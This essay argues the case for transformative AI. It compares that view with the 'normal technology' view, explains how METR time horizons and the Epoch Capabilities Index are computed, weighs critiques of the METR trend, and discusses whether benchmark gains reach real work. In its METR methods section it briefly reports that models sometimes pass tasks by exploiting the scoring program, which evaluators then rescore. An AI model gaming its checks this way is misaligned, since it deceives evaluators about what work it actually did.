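# The case for transformative AI: capability trends, developers' statements and arguments about intelligence and power

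## What the transformative view claims and what it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as writing, planning, proving theorems or driving a car. The most capable AI systems today are large models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data. A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the best of these models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

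The transformative view is the claim that AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but within years or a few decades rather than the century or so that the Industrial Revolution took in Britain. Some who hold this view expect cures for diseases and general abundance. Others fear that humanity will lose control of AI, and many people give both outcomes a real chance. These hopes and fears all depend on the claim that the change is coming, which rests on three grounds. First, measured capabilities of AI models have grown exponentially. Second, the people who build the leading models say that the change is near. Third, there are theoretical arguments that greater intelligence brings greater power and can improve itself.

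The main rival to the transformative view is the normal-technology view that AI will matter in the way electricity or the internet did, spreading over decades and staying under human control.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Roughly, he meant AI that sets off a change as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

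- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

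Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but added that he had seen no data or argument that justified confidence about dates. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme a change it meant, because others were using "transformative" and "fourth industrial revolution" for much smaller changes.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what a machine can do. AGI ordinarily means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The entry *Transformative AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, notes that transformative AI is instead defined by its effects on the world. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science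 as much as the Scientific Revolution did, yet be useless at most of what people do. It would be transformative without being AGI. A machine with every human ability might also change little for a long time if few institutions could use it.

Public usage is looser. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) recounts that President Trump proposed to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that frontier AI be called "super intelligence".

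Karnofsky's comparison with the Industrial Revolution also needs a standard for how large a change counts as "comparable". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, drew one from economic history. They concluded that past upheavals all involved practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Upheavals differ in breadth (how many areas of life they reach) and in extremity (how large the change is for its time). They used these features to define three levels.

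| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, irreversibly | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, with radical shifts in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

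The transformative view is a claim about the radical level of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that no single invention has clearly caused change of that kind. The Industrial Revolution came from a cluster of technologies, perhaps together with other social causes. They suggest that AI may be an exception because it is more a method that yields many technologies, from language processing to robotics, than a single technology.

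### The normal-technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the rival position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean small. They intend the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation to treat it as a tool that people can and should control. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, because firms must first turn capabilities into products and organisations must then restructure around them. They also want the debate to focus on power instead of intelligence, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

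They foresee a world in which people stay in charge through auditing, monitoring and automatic fail-safes, and a growing share of human work consists of specifying and supervising what AI does. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also leave military AI out of the analysis, which is a gap because one of Karnofsky's routes to transformation involves autonomous weapons.

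The two sides hardly disagree about the importance of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that AI is a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels, that puts him in the same row of the table as Karnofsky. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objected that a future in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI hardly deserves the word "normal", which seems a fair complaint about the label.

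The disagreement is about speed, autonomy and control. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel represents the transformative side well on speed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Narayanan thinks the slowest stage, in which organisations reshape themselves around AI, takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering.

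On autonomy, Patel expects AI to take over AI research itself. Narayanan, writing in September 2026, expects that even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify, people will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise and can't be skipped. On control, he and Kapoor hold that keeping AI under control requires no scientific breakthrough and does not look especially hard, while people who hold the fearful version of the transformative view deny this.

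Narayanan said in the keynote that the normal-technology framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He doubts that this would lead straight to superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials. But in September 2026 he conceded that human control could break down if the loop were fully closed, and he proposed regulating such loops.

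### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the debate is hard to settle because the two camps disagree mainly about how technological change works in history, and only secondarily about the technology itself. "Transformationalists" expect AGI soon and expect it to remake society, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can meet these expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists think the outcome is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but predict a different course, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making.

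The transformationalist idea is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965, I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

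The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared the singularity inevitable in 1983. Ten years later he argued that it would result from accelerating technology, an explosion of machine intelligence, and the competitive advantage that drives people to build such machines first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then proposed a general law that each technology grows fast and levels off in an S-shaped curve, but its successor starts a steeper curve, and together the curves add up to unending exponential growth. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected these arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had already absorbed Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas.

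Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues that everything subject to competition eventually levels off. But his own forecasts have sometimes been wrong. He fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Fisher and Severini conclude that any view on AI's long-term impact depends on answers to three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead one can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress as a whole is exponential, steady or slowing to a halt. Their conclusion is persuasive for the dispute over speed, because Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the electrification of factories and Kurzweil from computer chips, and testing a model cannot show which precedent applies.

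It is less persuasive about what machines can do, because much evidence on that question has appeared since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He says he changed his mind over three months because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check and signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. He could be misreading that evidence, but he bases his forecast on it rather than on a law of history. The idea's origins don't count against it either, since people can come to a true belief for doubtful reasons.

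### The case as an argument

Laid out as premises, the case for the transformative view runs as follows.

1. The capabilities of AI will go on rising, up to human level and past it.
2. Such capabilities confer great power or great economic output.
3. Nothing slows the effect to the pace of earlier technologies.

"Power" here means the ability to bring about what one wants, including against resistance. The premises don't specify who gets it. It could be the public, a company, a government or the AI systems themselves, and much of the difference between the hopeful and fearful versions of the view is about which of these they expect.

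The argument needs all three premises, and moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and gives each later premise 80% assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the probability that all three are true at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But the conclusion could be true even if premise 1 is false. Karnofsky deliberately allowed for AI that transforms the world through a few abilities while lacking many others.

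Each of the three grounds supports a different set of premises. Measured trends support premise 1 because they record what models can do. Theory supports premise 1 through the argument that AI can improve itself, and premise 2 through the argument that intelligence brings power. Developers assert all three premises. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is typical. In *Import AI 458* (2026), he wrote that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years, that it would bring immense change, and that a slowdown would probably be good if anyone could arrange one.

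Of the three grounds, only the developers' statements directly support premise 3, which is also the premise Narayanan and Kapoor dispute most strongly.

### Growth rates and the strength of evidence

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the quantity starts at N₀ and its doubling time is d, then after a time t it stands at

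N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the longest task a model can complete takes a skilled person an hour, and this length doubles every six months. It reaches 4 hours after one year, 16 after two, and 1,024 after five, which is about half a working year. If it doubles every twelve months instead, it reaches only 32 hours after five years. Such forecasts are therefore very sensitive to the doubling time, especially over long periods. They also assume that growth stays exponential. An S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost the same as exponential growth, which is why Kurzweil and Modis could draw opposite conclusions from similar data.

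To judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, one can ask how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

To find the odds one should give the claim after seeing the evidence, one multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. If someone thinks a claim is 20% likely, the odds are 1 to 4, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks. A company head's prediction of enormous change is weak evidence if company heads would make such predictions whether or not they were true. And if developers believe what they do because they have watched the capability trends, their statements and the trends are not independent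 evidence, so multiplying the two ratios would count the same evidence twice.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. Rapid progress on tests is much more probable if premise 1 is true than if it is false. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid progress too, and they wrote in their 2025 guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. If they are right, even a spectacular result is about equally likely under the transformative view and theirs, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An exception would be a capability that itself removes a cause of delay, such as AI that can reorganise a firm's work around AI.

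According to a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In his July 2026 keynote, he still described AI as a technology much more for collaborating with workers than for replacing them.

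## How the growth of AI capabilities is measured

Scores on ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can't support a claim that AI capabilities double every few months, because they stop at 100%, and the best models now approach the top of each new benchmark quickly. Researchers use two main alternatives. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

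### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues set out METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the long tasks, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a program that simulates financial trades by a factor of thirty. Every task is self-contained and verifiable, because a program scores the result.

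METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary average is. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

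METR then has the models attempt the same tasks, connecting each one to software that lets it run commands and use tools. Each model tried every task about eight times in the 2025 paper, and now tries each one six times. Each try counts as a success or a failure. Staff also look for tries in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and they rescore those.

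Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to this decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are the values that best fit the curve to the model's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

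Suppose an invented model attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, with these results:

| Time a person takes | Model's success rate (invented) | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 23% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 8% |

In the best fit, h is about one hour and β is about 0.6. At the 80% horizon, β times the bracketed part of the exponent must equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is roughly 12 minutes. By the same arithmetic, the 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds.

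One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stressed that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in units of human labour, not how long a model can work on its own. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. A long task in METR's sense is one in which each step depends on what came before, such as debugging a complicated system where every repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time.

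The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks. METR's reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for many tasks near a model's horizon, trying again doesn't help.

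### From under an hour to a working week

When the paper appeared in March 2025, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. They found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They estimated each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line.

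In January 2026, METR replaced the original tasks with a larger set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. It re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and the first four rows of the table below show some of the results. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview is from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Each date is when METR first published an estimate for that model.

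| Model | First estimate | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
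| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 h or more | too few hard tasks for a reliable upper limit |

The January figures are slightly too high. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20%.

The intervals get wider because METR's task set had too few tasks that were hard for the newer models. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With Mythos Preview, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were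 unreliable with that task set.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes harder tasks, some more open-ended and some that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on the verifiable tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on tasks that call for judgement.

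A rough check gives the same doubling time. An increase from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week is 48-fold, or about 5.6 doublings. Over the 20 months between the two publications, that is one doubling every 3.6 months. At the original paper's seven-month pace, the horizon would have reached only about six hours by November 2026.

So growth has been much faster recently than over the whole period since 2019, and the doubling time one quotes depends heavily on where one starts. METR's January 2026 analysis gives these figures:

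| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 figure for Time Horizon 1.1 uses the old estimates for models before 2023, because METR did not retest those models. Some of the confusion in press coverage comes from mixing up these periods. Newsroom America, for instance, writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that is the pace since 2023. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the November update means tenfold growth per year, which is well within the range in the table.

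### The gap between 50% and 80%

Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that they were four to six times shorter, and the gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 11. The 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, so the improvement was mainly in the chance of success on long tasks. For Mythos Preview, a few months later, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about four hours, about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

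Marcus argues that a chart of 50% success doesn't show how reliable models are, and he considers reliability the main problem with current AI. He points out that if METR required 80% or 95% success, the tasks Mythos Preview had supposedly exhausted could still measure a lot of improvement. He is right that a 50% horizon of 16 hours doesn't show that a model can be left to do 16-hour jobs.

But the growth rate hardly depends on the success rate chosen. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the two lines stay parallel, a fivefold gap and a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the 80% horizon about eight months behind the 50% horizon. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but it has not measured a 99% horizon. That would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

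### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The time horizon covers one collection of tasks. ECI covers many benchmarks, and it uses a technique that psychologists developed for exams, item response theory. The idea is to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from nothing but the record of who got what right. In a simple version, a model with capability C faces a benchmark with difficulty D, and

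P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a is how sharply that benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores at once.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model's scores put it 2 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 2 units below the difficulty of the hard one. A model that scores 50% is level with the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

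ECI's formula is nearly the same as METR's. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the time horizon as an application of item response theory that uses human working time as a proxy for difficulty, which is why horizons are given in hours. ECI doesn't tie difficulty to an outside quantity like time. This lets it combine very different benchmarks, but it also makes the scale arbitrary, so doubling every score or adding 100 to each would lose no information.

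A gain of five points therefore means that a model's chances of success improve on all the benchmarks in the index, by an amount the formula specifies for each. The gain does not translate into a percentage increase in capability or show which jobs the model can now do. The index also cannot measure an ability that none of its benchmarks test. Naam calls ECI a general "IQ" score for AI, which fairly describes the statistics but suggests a breadth that a collection of benchmarks may lack.

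Naam also reports that, among the models METR has tested, an increase of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule of thumb, a model that scores ten points higher can do tasks four times as long, and a steady yearly gain in points means that task length grows exponentially.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index (AECI), which it can also use to score unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on AECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and its caution that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used AECI to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is close to METR's figure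 of a working week but only weakly supports it, because converting index points into hours relies on METR's earlier time horizons.

ECI is more useful for checking sudden jumps. When Mythos Preview appeared to leap ahead on METR's chart, Marcus noted that it was not far off the existing ECI trend. This suggests some of the leap was either noise at the top of METR's range or an improvement specific to software.

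### Witkin's critique

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger humanity, and that it is hard to say what it does reveal. His main complaints are that the tasks are contrived and that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

These complaints are easier to judge if the level of METR's line is separated from its slope. The level is the length of a model's horizon today, in hours, and the slope is how fast the horizon doubles. An error that makes every task look twice as long as it is doubles every model's horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks, or between old and new models, can change the slope.

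The sample of people is small. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks are the worst affected. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original set. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the 2025 paper's authors explained that the team had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars.

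The people METR hired were also new to the code they worked on, which matters more than their number. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this unfamiliarity on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held for week-long tasks, which nobody has shown, someone who knew the code well would finish a 40-hour task in two to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* points to a similar range from records of the company's own research work, estimating that agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026.

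On the other hand, the tasks may be harder than their recorded lengths suggest, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts. In the two suites with the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and those who failed would presumably have needed more time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons would also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

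Witkin's complaint about the testers therefore counts strongly against METR's estimates of the level of AI capabilities, but only weakly against its estimate of their growth rate. The choice of testers could still distort the growth rate if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility but could not test it without more data from METR. Suppose that METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, that the error grows steadily with task length on a logarithmic scale, and that week-long tasks really take half as long as METR estimates. The doubling time would then be about 4 months instead of 3.6. If week-long tasks really took only a tenth as long, it would be about 5 months, still shorter than the seven months that METR first reported.

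The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, mostly because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes these changes to a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new tasks, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them.

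Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem when they re-analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. The leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 in March 2023, at about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, at about 40, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may be an artefact of the tasks. This can't explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

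### Contrived tasks and other kinds of work

METR largely accepts Witkin's other complaint, that the tasks are contrived. Kwa and colleagues listed ways their tasks differ from real work. A program scores every answer, which leaves little room for value judgements. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve scarce resources, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few of the tasks.

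To see whether this distorts the trend, they scored the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, the models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. So messiness also seems to reduce the models' performance more than their rate of improvement, though all of these tasks were clean enough to score automatically, and the test provides little evidence about work that isn't.

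Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to widely used open-source software. Growth was again exponential, with a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark understates how long its easier repairs would take people unfamiliar with the code, which would make progress look faster than it was. If so, an error that varies with task length roughly doubled the measured growth rate. Horizons based on researchers' estimates of human times, which METR used for most of its longest tasks, deserve caution for the same reason.

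METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, concludes that the resulting horizons summarize one benchmark and depend on the people and problems chosen. A measured horizon of one week therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a week's work in every field.

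The slope of the trend also varies, though less. *Think Fast* (2026) measures horizons for models that must answer without first writing out any reasoning. These horizons also grew exponentially, but took about a year to double, with doubling times ranging from 246 to 387 days across subject areas. The differences between subjects are uncertain because some rest on few benchmarks. The slower overall growth suggests that a good part of the rapid growth on METR's chart comes from models learning to reason at length and use tools, rather than from better immediate answers.

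Witkin is right that METR's chart can't show which jobs AI is able to take over. But the checks that METR and its critics have run conflict with his stronger claim that it shows almost nothing. On well-specified software tasks that a program can score, the length of the tasks that models complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. None of the proposed corrections to the human completion times comes close to removing that growth.

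## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

METR's tasks have two properties that much paid work lacks. They are self-contained, so a newcomer can start from the written instructions alone. They are also verifiable, so someone can check the result quickly and reliably, usually by running a program. Code that must pass a set of tests is verifiable, and so is a formal proof. Choosing a research topic is mostly unverifiable, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. If AI has improved mainly at self-contained, verifiable work, its usefulness could grow much more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

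Higher scores on similar benchmarks can't show whether benchmark gains carry over to real work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. Performance on work that nobody designed as a test is better evidence.

### Why training favours checkable work

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that this is harder to do where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Researchers might need a year to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing, while a program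 can score a piece of code in seconds.

A researcher at METR points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as training material. So to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate real-world performance at all, evaluators would have to invent more realistic exercises than the ones AI companies use in training.

A reliable check is also valuable after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. If a program can recognise the correct solution, 500 attempts will almost always produce a usable answer, though they cost more to run than one. Without such a program, somebody has to find about five good answers among 500. Real attempts often share the same flaw, so the gain is usually smaller than this.

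Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. It saw no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted and in which models have no external tools, but it had too little data to rule one out.

Models also lag on some work for reasons other than a lack of verification. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Verification is not the main problem in these screen tasks, since a program can often check whether an agent clicked the right button. The METR researcher put one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in a real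 kitchen at about two minutes.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when a program can check the answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible in general. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026) reports that an internal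 OpenAI model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

These problems had no known solutions that a model could have memorised, so solving them shows that AI can do well on more than exercises that closely resemble its training material.

Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the work took precision and stamina more than invention. The agents had to keep a very long piece of work consistent, an ability METR's longest tasks are meant to measure.

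Automatic checking let mathematicians trust the Riemann proof before anyone could have read it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter as thezvi, reports in *AI #196* that the proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would have needed about 24 working years to read it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

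These results are weaker evidence about whether models can choose what to work on and whether they are reliable. Mathematicians had stated each problem precisely long before any model tried it, and one correct proof was enough, however many attempts failed. An agent that pays bills needs to be right every time, because each mistake costs someone money.

Progress in writing is much harder to judge than progress in mathematics, because no proof checker can settle whether prose is good. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems in 30 months but is still quite a bad long-form writer. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, gave models the lead-up to a scene from an obscure old detective novel. They wrote better when she asked them to predict the next scene than when she asked them to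 write it, which suggests that they have some of the skill but don't use it by default. Another commentator in the same newsletter called Google's Gemini Neon "great at writing".

### Tasks that call for judgement

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that depend on judgement and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so an evaluation can apparently clear METR's bar without being one its staff would want to use.

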